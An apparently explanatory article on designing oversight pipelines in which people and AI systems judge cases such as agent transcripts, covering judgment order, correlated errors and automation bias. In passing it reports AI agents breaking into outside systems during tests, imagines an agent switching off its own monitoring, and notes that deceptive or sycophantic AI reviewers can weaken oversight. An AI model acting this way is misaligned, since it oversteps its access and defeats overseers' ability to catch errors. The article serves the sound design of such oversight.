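# Ordering human and AI judgments so that they stay independent in oversight

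## Human and AI judgments in an oversight pipeline

An oversight pipeline is a fixed procedure in which people and AI systems judge cases in order to catch errors or misconduct. A case may be a mammogram, a paper submitted to a journal, or the log of what an AI agent did on a company's computers. Each judge gives a verdict, for example "cancer suspected" or "no violation", and the procedure turns the verdicts into an action, such as recalling the patient, rejecting the paper, or suspending the agent. Much of the design concerns who judges first and who sees whose verdict before giving their own. A reviewer who has already read "no violation" from an AI system may repeat it, in which case the second verdict adds little evidence to the first.

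Monitoring AI agents is a recent use of such pipelines. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands and browsing the internet, and its transcript records those steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, then trigger automated safeguards or human review. Companies combine several kinds of judge. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal activity), a model that reviews the transcript, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and, finally, a human response.

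AI does most of the reading because there are too many transcripts for people to get through. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 76 years to read those at a minute each. People review far fewer transcripts, about 50 a week in Anthropic's routine monitoring, according to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

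People stay in the pipeline partly because AI reviewers make mistakes. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote the evaluation group METR, which used AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts from a break-in by OpenAI's agents. METR warned that one model it used would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. People also stay because somebody has to answer for the decision, which an AI system cannot do.

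### An example with numbers

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts a week, and 200 of them contain a violation, an action that the company's rules forbid. A human reviewer working alone misses 20% of the violations, or 40, and an AI reviewer working alone misses 10%, or 20. The number that both miss depends on how much their misses overlap.

The numbers are invented, but gaps like this do occur. In a study of German breast screening, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and an AI program found 115 cancers between them. The average radiologist caught 76.5% of these and the program 88.7%. Both percentages are somewhat too high, because the 115 don't include cancers that everyone missed.

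The "human reviewer" in the example must be a team or a person who sees only part of the queue, because one person reading all 10,000 transcripts in a 40-hour week would have 14.4 seconds for each.

### The possible orders

In the AI-first order, the person sees the AI's verdict before recording one.

> AI judges the case → person sees the case together with the AI's verdict → person records the final verdict

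*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review of 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions, lists "concurrent paradigm" and "one-step workflow" as other names for this arrangement. AI-first was the most common order in the review, accounting for 67 of the 131 coded sequences of steps. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls radiology software used this way a "concurrent reader".

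A pipeline can put the AI's judgment first without anyone having chosen that order. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to fit AI into screening, includes designs in which the software decides how many people, if any, read an image. Agent monitoring often works similarly, with people seeing only the transcripts an AI has flagged. Reviewers can then infer the AI's verdict from a transcript's presence in the queue, even if the screen hides it. To hide the verdict, the queue would also have to include transcripts the AI had not flagged.

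The human-first order makes the person commit before the AI's answer appears.

> Person records a verdict → AI's verdict appears → person keeps the first verdict or revises it

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the person's first verdict as provisional. The second verdict is the one that counts, and it is not blind. This order is also called the "sequential paradigm", the "two-step workflow" and, in radiology, AI as "second reader". *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the accountant first writes down a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 percent. The AI panel stays hidden until all of this is on record.

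In the mutually blind order, person and AI each record a verdict before either sees the other's.

> Person records a verdict; AI separately records a verdict → the pipeline compares the two → a rule or a further judge settles any disagreement

During the study by Lehnen and colleagues, two radiologists at a German screening unit read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software scored the same images as a third reader. If either radiologist found the images suspicious, or the software gave its highest risk score, the case went to a consensus conference, where the radiologists could look at the software's findings. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a second person settles disagreements by breaking the tie. Designs like these are rare in research on AI-assisted decisions. The review of 105 articles has no category for them and mentions, under "others", one experiment that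 averaged separate human and AI answers.

Human-first and mutually blind pipelines can both begin with independent verdicts from a person and an AI. In a human-first pipeline, the person then sees the AI's verdict and decides again, so the final answer mixes the two judgments in proportions that nobody controls. A mutually blind pipeline keeps both verdicts unchanged and combines them in some other way.

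The remaining possibility is that the AI receives the human verdict before it judges.

> Person records a verdict → AI receives the case and the person's verdict → AI records its verdict → a rule or a person decides

Designers may want the AI to see the human's verdict, for instance when its job is to check a colleague's work and say what the colleague overlooked. The AI can also see the verdict by accident, through a reviewer's comment left in the file, a status field reading "cleared", or an earlier message in the same chat. Such accidents are especially likely in human-first pipelines, because a human verdict is already somewhere in the system when the AI runs.

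### How one verdict distorts another

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a number or verdict encountered earlier. A buyer who has seen a used car advertised at £9,000 will tend to value it more highly than a buyer who has seen no price, even if both inspect it with equal care. Language models can also anchor on a figure that appears earlier in their input. In an oversight pipeline, the anchor is usually the other judge's verdict, but people can also anchor on their own, because someone who has just written "no violation, 90% confident" has a position to defend.

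Automation bias is narrower. It means accepting a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led to rejecting it, as when a driver steers into a visibly flooded lane because the navigation app shows the road as open. Accepting a wrong verdict is not always automation bias, because a reviewer with no contrary evidence and a usually reliable AI may have acted sensibly. In agent monitoring, the dangerous form is accepting a false "all clear", because probably no one will reopen a transcript that both judges have passed.

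The opposite failing is to under-use advice by keeping one's own answer when the advice was better. For example, a driver might ignore an app's warning of a jam, take the usual road home and sit in traffic for an hour. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call rejecting accurate advice "underreliance" and accepting inaccurate advice "overreliance", and point out that a person who judges after the AI has to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice. The same reviewer can make both mistakes. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the AI will not help much if they cannot tell when it is wrong, because they will reject more of its good verdicts as well as more of its bad ones.

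Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view a person has expressed. For example, a chatbot might praise a business plan when the user calls it brilliant, but list the same plan's flaws when the user calls it weak. This is a particular problem in an oversight pipeline because a sycophantic reviewer's agreement looks like confirmation. If the human reviewer in the example passes one of the 40 violations and the AI then reads that verdict, the AI may pass it as well, even though it would have flagged the transcript without seeing the verdict.

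### Blind judgments and uncorrelated errors

A blind judgment is a verdict recorded before the judge has seen any other judge's verdict on the case. A designer can ensure this by controlling what appears on the human judge's screen and in the model's input, and can prove it afterwards from timestamps.

Error correlation is the degree to which two judges go wrong on the same cases. Hiding one judge's verdict from the other prevents copying, but it cannot remove correlation that comes from shared causes. Two judges who have never communicated will both miss a violation if the transcript breaks off before the incriminating command, or if the agent disguised that command in a form neither can read. Both may work from a rulebook that doesn't mention the offence. An AI reviewer that learned its task from human reviewers' past verdicts may have picked up their habitual mistakes along with their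 skill.

Overlap in what two judges know matters even when each judge is good. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who has some private information and also receives a signal from an AI. In that model, when their information overlaps heavily, showing the person the AI's signal is never the best option, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. A designer therefore needs to check the logs to see whether two reviewers judged blind, and test them on cases with known answers to see whether they fail on the same ones.

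The word "blind" is also ambiguous, because in peer review it usually means that names are hidden. In double-blind review, referees and authors do not know each other's identities, but a referee may still have read another referee's report. The word is used the same way in medicine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers received the first reader's marks on the mammogram. For half of the cases they were also told whether a radiologist or an AI had made the marks, and for the other half they were "blinded" to this. Even in the "blinded" half they knew the first reader's verdict, so their judgments were not blind in the sense that matters for independence.

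### Three aims that can conflict

Most comparisons of human-AI procedures use average accuracy, the share of all cases in which the final verdict is right. This measure suits a balanced set of cases but is a poor one when violations are rare. In the example, a reviewer who cleared all 10,000 transcripts unread would be right 98% of the time. The AI reviewer finds 180 of the 200 violations. If it also flags 5% of the clean transcripts, the false-alarm rate at which Hall and Thompson report how much AI auditors catch, it makes 490 false alarms and 20 misses, and its accuracy is 94.9%. That is lower than the accuracy of the reviewer who reads nothing, even though the AI reviewer is preferable, so accuracy has to be reported with separate counts of misses and false alarms.

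Catching the AI's errors is a different aim from raising average accuracy. A pipeline that always follows the AI is exactly as accurate as the AI and catches none of its mistakes. Suppose instead that the person overrules the AI on 30 transcripts and is right about 12 of them. This corrects 12 errors and introduces 18, so average accuracy falls. The company may still prefer this result if one of the 12 transcripts showed an agent switching off its own monitoring and the 18 new errors are trivial. AI errors also tend to repeat, because a weakness in one model recurs in every transcript of the same kind, and an agent that found the weakness could exploit it. METR conceded that its analysis would not have held up if the AI agents doing the reading had been deceptive.

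The third aim is to know who is answerable. As Berger and colleagues note, the law and professional ethics can hold a human expert to account but not an algorithm, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. Under *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical work, anything that calls for human judgment can go out only once there is a record that an identified and authorised person produced or accepted it. The framework acknowledges that "Human authority does not imply human correctness".

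It is easiest to make one person answerable when that person decides last, having seen everything, but this is also when the AI's verdict has the most influence on them. The framework treats having the person judge first as an optional precaution, and its guarantee of human release holds without it. A reviewer could therefore satisfy the guarantee by accepting 10,000 AI verdicts a week, at 14.4 seconds each, without catching any errors. In a mutually blind pipeline, neither verdict influences the other, but if a formula settles disagreements, the person may have to answer for a decision they opposed.

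## How much independent judgments are worth

A second judge is useful on cases where the first one errs and the second does not. If the person in a pipeline errs on exactly the same cases as the AI, the company pays for a second verdict that adds no information. Two formulas, one for estimates that the pipeline averages and one for yes-or-no verdicts, show how the benefit shrinks as error correlation rises.

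### Averaging estimates

Some pipelines ask each judge for a number, such as a severity score from 0 to 100, and take the average. Let n be the number of judges, s the standard deviation of one judge's errors (roughly the size of a typical error), and r the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The correlation is 0 if the two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. We measure it between errors because good judges' scores may correlate strongly just from following the truth, which is harmless.

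The variance of the sum of the n errors consists of n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) covariances of rs² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

> s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent judges r is 0 and the variance is s²/n. The number of independent judges who would do as well as the n correlated ones is therefore:

> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth about 1.67 independent judges. If each judge is typically off by 10 points, the average of their five scores is typically off by 7.7 points, compared with 4.5 if their errors were independent. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. At r = 0.5 that limit is 2, and a hundred judges are worth 1.98.

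*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives the general theory for sources whose errors depend on each other. Such sources are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. The simple formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate and equally correlated. It also leaves out bias. If every judge scores 10 points too low, the average is also 10 points too low.

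### Two verdicts on the same case

Let p be the chance that the person misses a violation and q the chance that the AI misses it. The symbol φ (phi) stands for the correlation between the two misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use this standard expression for joint errors:

> chance that both miss = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

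The first term is the chance that both miss a violation if their errors are independent, and the second is what correlation adds. In the running example, the person misses 20% of the 200 violations and the AI misses 10%, so pq is 2% and the square root is 12%. The chance that both miss a violation is then 2% at φ = 0, 5.6% at φ = 0.3 and 8% at φ = 0.5. Together they miss 4, 11 or 16 violations a week, even though each judge's own miss rate stays the same.

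In this example φ cannot rise above 0.67, the value at which the person misses every violation that the AI misses and so adds nothing to its catches. A φ of 0.5 is therefore closer to the maximum than it may sound.

Correlation also changes what agreement proves. Suppose that the person, like the AI, flags 5% of the clean transcripts by mistake, and that φ is the same for these false alarms as for misses. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a transcript contains a violation after both judges have cleared it:

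> 0.02m / (0.02m + 0.98c)

Here 0.02 is the share of transcripts with a violation, m is the chance that both judges miss a violation, and c is the chance that both clear a clean transcript. The same reasoning applies when both judges flag a transcript.

| φ | Violations both miss | AI misses that the person catches | Chance of a violation if both clear | Chance of a violation if both flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
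| 0 | 4 | 16 | 1 in 2,212 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 11 | 9 | 1 in 803 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 1 in 568 | 38% |

With the AI's verdict alone, a cleared transcript has a 1 in 467 chance of containing a violation, and a flagged one has a 27% chance. At φ = 0.5, the person's agreement barely improves on this. A manager who assumed independence would expect 4 violations a week among the transcripts both judges cleared, when there are 16. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this mistake correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent confirmation and so counting it twice.

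Independence is valuable only if the pipeline uses the disagreements it produces. Guo and colleagues show that tossing a coin whenever two judges disagree gives the average of their accuracies, whatever the correlation. In the example, the coin toss misses 30 violations at both φ = 0 and φ = 0.5. Acting whenever either judge raises a flag misses only 4 violations when the judges are independent and 16 when they are correlated, but it also produces more false alarms when they are independent (956 against 723). A hybrid confirmation tree instead sends disagreements to a second person.

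### Correlation without copying

Blind judges can reach a φ of 0.3 just because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose 150 of the 200 violations are easy and 50 are hard. The person misses 6 easy ones and 34 hard ones, and the AI misses 3 easy ones and 17 hard ones, so their totals are still 40 and 20. If their misses are independent within each group, they both miss about 12 violations, nearly all of them hard, and φ over the whole set is 0.32. Hiding the verdicts would not prevent any of these 12 shared misses, but a different kind of judge might catch some of them if it found the hard cases easy.

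Shared evidence, the subject of *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987), has the same effect. For estimates, r can be read as the share of error variance from common sources. At r = 0.5, half the variance is common to all the judges, and averaging removes only the other half. If the common half comes from an AI-written summary that both reviewers read, letting one of them read the raw log would directly reduce that shared error.

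When an AI has learned from the same reviewers' past verdicts, tests may not reveal the mistakes it shares with them. If the company tests the AI against those reviewers' labels, a shared mistake counts as correct for both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar distortion between models. Using one model's answers in place of the truth overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

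### Panels of AI reviewers

An easy way to get more verdicts is to ask several AI models and take a majority vote. The classical argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, approaching 100%. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three such voters is right 89.6% of the time, and a vote of nine is right 98% of the time.

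The theorem fails once the voters share a cause of error. Suppose that every voter gets the same 10% of cases wrong, and that on the rest each voter is independently right eight times out of nine. Each voter is still right 80% of the time, but the majority of nine is right only 89.9% of the time, and adding more voters can't raise that above 90%. The correlation (φ) between any two voters' errors is 0.44.

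Measured panels of language models look much like this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average φ was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, but independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent, and unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

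Ambiguity explains only a little of this result. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the models may share a defensible reading that was marked wrong. But on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones. On a separate test of choosing the better of two AI responses, they were worth 2.0. The best single model matched or beat the panel on most of these tests, and on the panel's main test it was only 0.2 percentage points behind.

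More capable models seem to share more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a measure called CAPA:

> (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, so a score of 0 means independence. The researchers sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

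Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Across more than 350 models, they measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. This happened 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% on another, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did accurate models that had neither in common. These percentages are evidence that models go wrong for common reasons, but they can't be used in the joint-miss formula because two judges who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question always agree.

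Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The multiple is this large because, under the joint-miss formula, a given correlation increases joint errors proportionally more when judges seldom err. For example, two judges who each err on 8% of cases would both err on 0.64% of cases if they were independent, but on 4.8% at φ = 0.56.

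It is less clear whether using models from different companies helps. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company, and Kohli found only a small difference. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops, found a larger difference (0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families). The table compares the panels in the three studies.

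| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models from seven families, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 model and prompt combinations, product labels | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 5 smaller open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| The same 6 plus 5 smaller open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Adding weaker models doubled the effective number in the last row, because their errors hardly correlated with those of the leading models. But the panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68%. The effective number measures how much evidence is left after allowing for correlated errors. It doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote,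 which can fall even as independence rises if the new members are inaccurate enough.

Overlap between AI models also matters when the agent under review is a model, because an AI reviewer may be weakest at spotting the errors of agents built on similar models. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 others. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

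### A person beside an AI

People's errors differ more from an AI model's than another model's errors do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. The human verdict on each item was the most common answer among three raters. It was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The errors of people and models correlated at 0.41, while those of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.60.

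In the running example, a person with a φ of 0.41 would catch about 6 of the AI's 20 misses. A second AI with the same 20% miss rate and a φ of 0.60 would catch fewer than 2. Raw accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the second judge. On seven of the eight datasets, the raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although the raters were less accurate overall. On one set of robot tasks, the raters refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused 2 that the raters accepted. The datasets were chosen because models made many mistakes on them, so people would have less to correct in a pipeline with an easier workload.

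Expert judges in medicine show a similar pattern. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in about 51% of all cases, and in 30–38% of the cases where a given model had failed to list it. If the errors were independent, the second figure would also be about 51%, so the physicians found the models' hard cases harder than average, but they could still correct about a third of the failures. The models, all from 2023 and early 2024, agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong.

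How much people and models struggle with the same cases depends on the task. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a 2026 study of everyday reasoning, found that people and 46 open models struggled with many of the same questions, and that changing one word could shift the accuracy of both in the same direction. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found that people were least accurate on mathematical questions and most accurate on questions about images, while models did best on mathematics and worst on images. The two groups answered overlapping but different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. A designer therefore cannot apply a φ from one of these studies to another kind of case.

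Keeping the person blind to the AI's answer preserves whatever difference exists between their judgments. Shi and colleagues also had raters work with a list of up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. On the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, unassisted raters were right 36.7% of the time and assisted raters 20.6%. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62.5% for unassisted raters and 61.7% for assisted raters, because the assisted raters did better where Sonnet was right. The researchers could not show that they had assigned raters to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups may account for part of the drop.

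### When independence is worth little

Independence matters less when one judge is far better than the other. Suppose the AI's typical error on a severity score is 3 points, the person's is 9, and their errors are uncorrelated. A plain average then has 2.5 times the variance of the AI's score alone. The best weighting gives the person's score a tenth of the weight, and its variance is 10% lower than that of the AI's score alone. If the errors have a correlation of one third instead, the best weight for the person's score is zero.

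With verdicts, a weak judge can still help by catching a few of the strong judge's misses, but it may not catch any. A 2026 study of rare orthopaedic diseases compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with intermediate and senior physicians on 40 cases, counting a group as right if more than half its members were. Before seeing any AI output, both groups failed on 13 cases that the model solved, and neither solved any of the 4 that it missed. Blind second opinions from these physicians would therefore have corrected nothing at the group level, though individual physicians may have been right. Forty cases are also too few to rule out rare corrections. A strong model also succeeded where people failed in *The Shared Word* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 solved 72.5% of the 43 difficult Dutch word puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong.

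Blinding also achieves little if the person and the AI would make mostly the same errors anyway. If the AI misses 20 cases and a person judging blind would miss 18 of them, showing the person the AI's verdict first can lose at most two corrections. Guo and colleagues argue that when the two judges' errors are correlated above a certain threshold, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better judge. Their simple formula for that threshold holds only for judges not much better than chance, so it is not a reliable way to decide whether a competent reviewer is worth keeping.

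Prompting an AI to think differently doesn't reliably make its errors less correlated with human errors. In forecasting experiments, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tried prompts that told models to correct for human errors, argue against the human's reasoning or rely on other information. Several prompts shifted the correlation between human and AI errors, but only 1 of the 12 combinations of prompt and task turned it from positive to negative. Most pipelines don't need a negative correlation, since even a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 would save 5 violations a week in the running example. But very few prompts made the combined forecasts better than the human ones.

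## Having the person judge before seeing the AI

In the human-first order, the person records a judgment before seeing the AI's advice, then sees the advice before making a final decision. Results are mixed on whether this improves final decisions. People who commit to a judgment first are often better at resisting bad advice, but they may also resist good advice, so the better order depends largely on how often the AI is wrong.

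### What the person records

In the running example, a reviewer fills in a short form with a verdict, a confidence level and a reason, as in the accounting protocol described earlier. The form locks when the reviewer submits it, and the AI's verdict appears only after that. The reviewer can then confirm or change their verdict, but the pipeline saves this decision as a second record and leaves the first untouched. If reviewers could edit the first record, nobody could later tell whether they had agreed with the AI independently or copied its verdict.

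The confidence level shows whether a reviewer who disagreed with the AI was sure or guessing, and the reason shows whether two judges who flagged the same transcript saw the same problem. The form also needs a "cannot tell" option, because a forced guess recorded in the log looks like a considered verdict.

When people see a question a second time, its layout may affect how often they revise their answer. In the experiment reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants chose an answer and rated their confidence before seeing any advice. They then saw the question again with their first choice filled in, and could confirm or change it. Filling in the first choice saves time, but makes keeping that choice slightly easier than changing it.

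Hiding the AI's verdict achieves little if an AI-written summary reveals it. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people the Amazon descriptions of four products, followed by customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews, in either order. Participants rated each product at every stage. The summaries swayed participants more when shown before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so asking people whether a summary affected them is not a reliable check. Opinions about products have no right answers, so the experiment measured influence, not error. But a summary at the top of a transcript could sway the person judging it in the same way, as could evidence selected by the AI, even without a verdict.

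### Measuring the influence of advice

Psychologists have studied the human-first sequence since at least the 1990s under the name of the judge-advisor method. A "judge" makes an estimate, receives another estimate from an "advisor", and then gives a final answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe the usual measure of how far the judge moves:

> weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

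If a reviewer gives a transcript a severity score of 40, the AI gives it 70, and the reviewer settles on 52, the weight of advice is 12/30, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means the reviewer adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the reviewer's first score.

According to the research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, while 0.5 would generally be rational for well-intentioned, independent advice. The 0.5 figure applies when both judges are equally accurate. If the AI's typical error is 3 points and the person's is 9, as in the previous section's example, the best weight for the AI's score is 0.9, and a reviewer who gave it 0.3 would lose most of its benefit.

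The weight people give to advice can depend on its apparent source as well as its accuracy. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge written cases of possible urinary tract infection before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. The signal was equally accurate for all of them, but some saw it labelled as an AI prediction and others as a dipstick test result. The label alone made a 41% difference to how far physicians updated their beliefs.

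For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers count changes of mind. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) sorts cases into eight patterns according to whether the person's first verdict, the AI's advice and the person's final verdict were right. Switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one is evidence of automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer after seeing the AI's right one is evidence of under-use of advice. Researchers cannot make these counts from an AI-first pipeline's logs because the logs contain no verdict from before the person saw the AI's advice.

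Rosbach and colleagues counted such changes among 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 67 moved across the threshold to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. The researchers report those 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%.

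By this count the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good, but it also reduced the average error, which fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure. The denominator of the 7% figure includes verdicts that could not have shown automation bias, such as those where the AI was right, so the rate among verdicts that could have shown it must be higher. But no group repeated the task without the AI, and some experts might have crossed the threshold anyway when they saw an image again after two weeks.

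A 10-second countdown on half of the images made these harmful changes worse, though not more frequent. The average error in such cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Experts also moved further towards the AI's estimates when they were short of time. Any pipeline that gives its reviewers 14.4 seconds per transcript could have the same problems.

### Experiments that compare the two orders

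Strong evidence for judging first comes from teacher training. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three equal groups. One judged before seeing the AI's recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four rationales. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched a key that seven experts had reviewed.

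Half of the recommendations were correct, and the other half contained a deliberate, plausible mistake. One scenario described a student who rarely volunteered in class but took notes and completed tasks. The misleading recommendation treated the student's silence as a sign of low engagement and suggested calling on students at random.

When the advice was misleading, the human-first group was right 53.5% of the time and the AI-first group 37.3%. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.91 times as high in the human-first group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.41 to 2.59. The AI-first group copied both parts of the misleading recommendation in 46.8% of cases, and the human-first group in 25.8%. The AI-first group was less accurate than the group without AI, while the human-first group did about as well as if it had received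 no advice.

When the AI's advice was correct, accuracy did not differ significantly between the human-first group (65.2%) and the AI-first group (66.2%). Both groups rejected a good deal of correct advice, so under-use is not limited to people who judge first. But the trial was too small to rule out a real loss of accuracy from judging first when the advice is correct. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.60 to 1.13, and its lower end corresponds to a loss of about 12 percentage points.

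Two details of the procedure should, if anything, have helped the AI-first group resist misleading advice. The procedure prompted this group to reread the scenario before their final answer and did not show them the recommendation again at that stage. The human-first group saw the recommendation immediately before their final answer. The extra step is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of judging first. That advantage may still be smaller among experienced professionals, or when the AI's mistakes are less carefully designed to persuade.

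A trial with physicians gave a mixed result. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians entered the case, read the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the human-first group, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis and a comparison of the two sets of answers, and revised or kept what they had written. Graders marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group they came from.

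The AI-first group scored 85%. The human-first group scored 75% before consulting the AI, which served as the trial's baseline without AI, and 82% after. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial had the power to detect only differences of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

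The human-first physicians did use the AI. After they saw its analysis, their scores on the actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But the AI averaged 87% on its own, so most of its advice was good, and physicians had more to gain by accepting it than by keeping their first answers.

The advice that the human-first group received was also less independent than it seemed. After the trial, the researchers compared the AI's lists with physicians' first answers in 58 cases. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases in the human-first group, but in only 3% when the AI had not seen a physician's answers. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in its input and evidently influenced it.

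The trial therefore compared an independent AI opinion given first with an AI opinion given second that was partly copied from the physician's answers. A human-first pipeline that kept those answers away from the AI might have done better, though the trial cannot show this. The overlap analysis is tentative, because the researchers decided on it only after noticing the pattern, and the 58 cases came from just two of the written scenarios.

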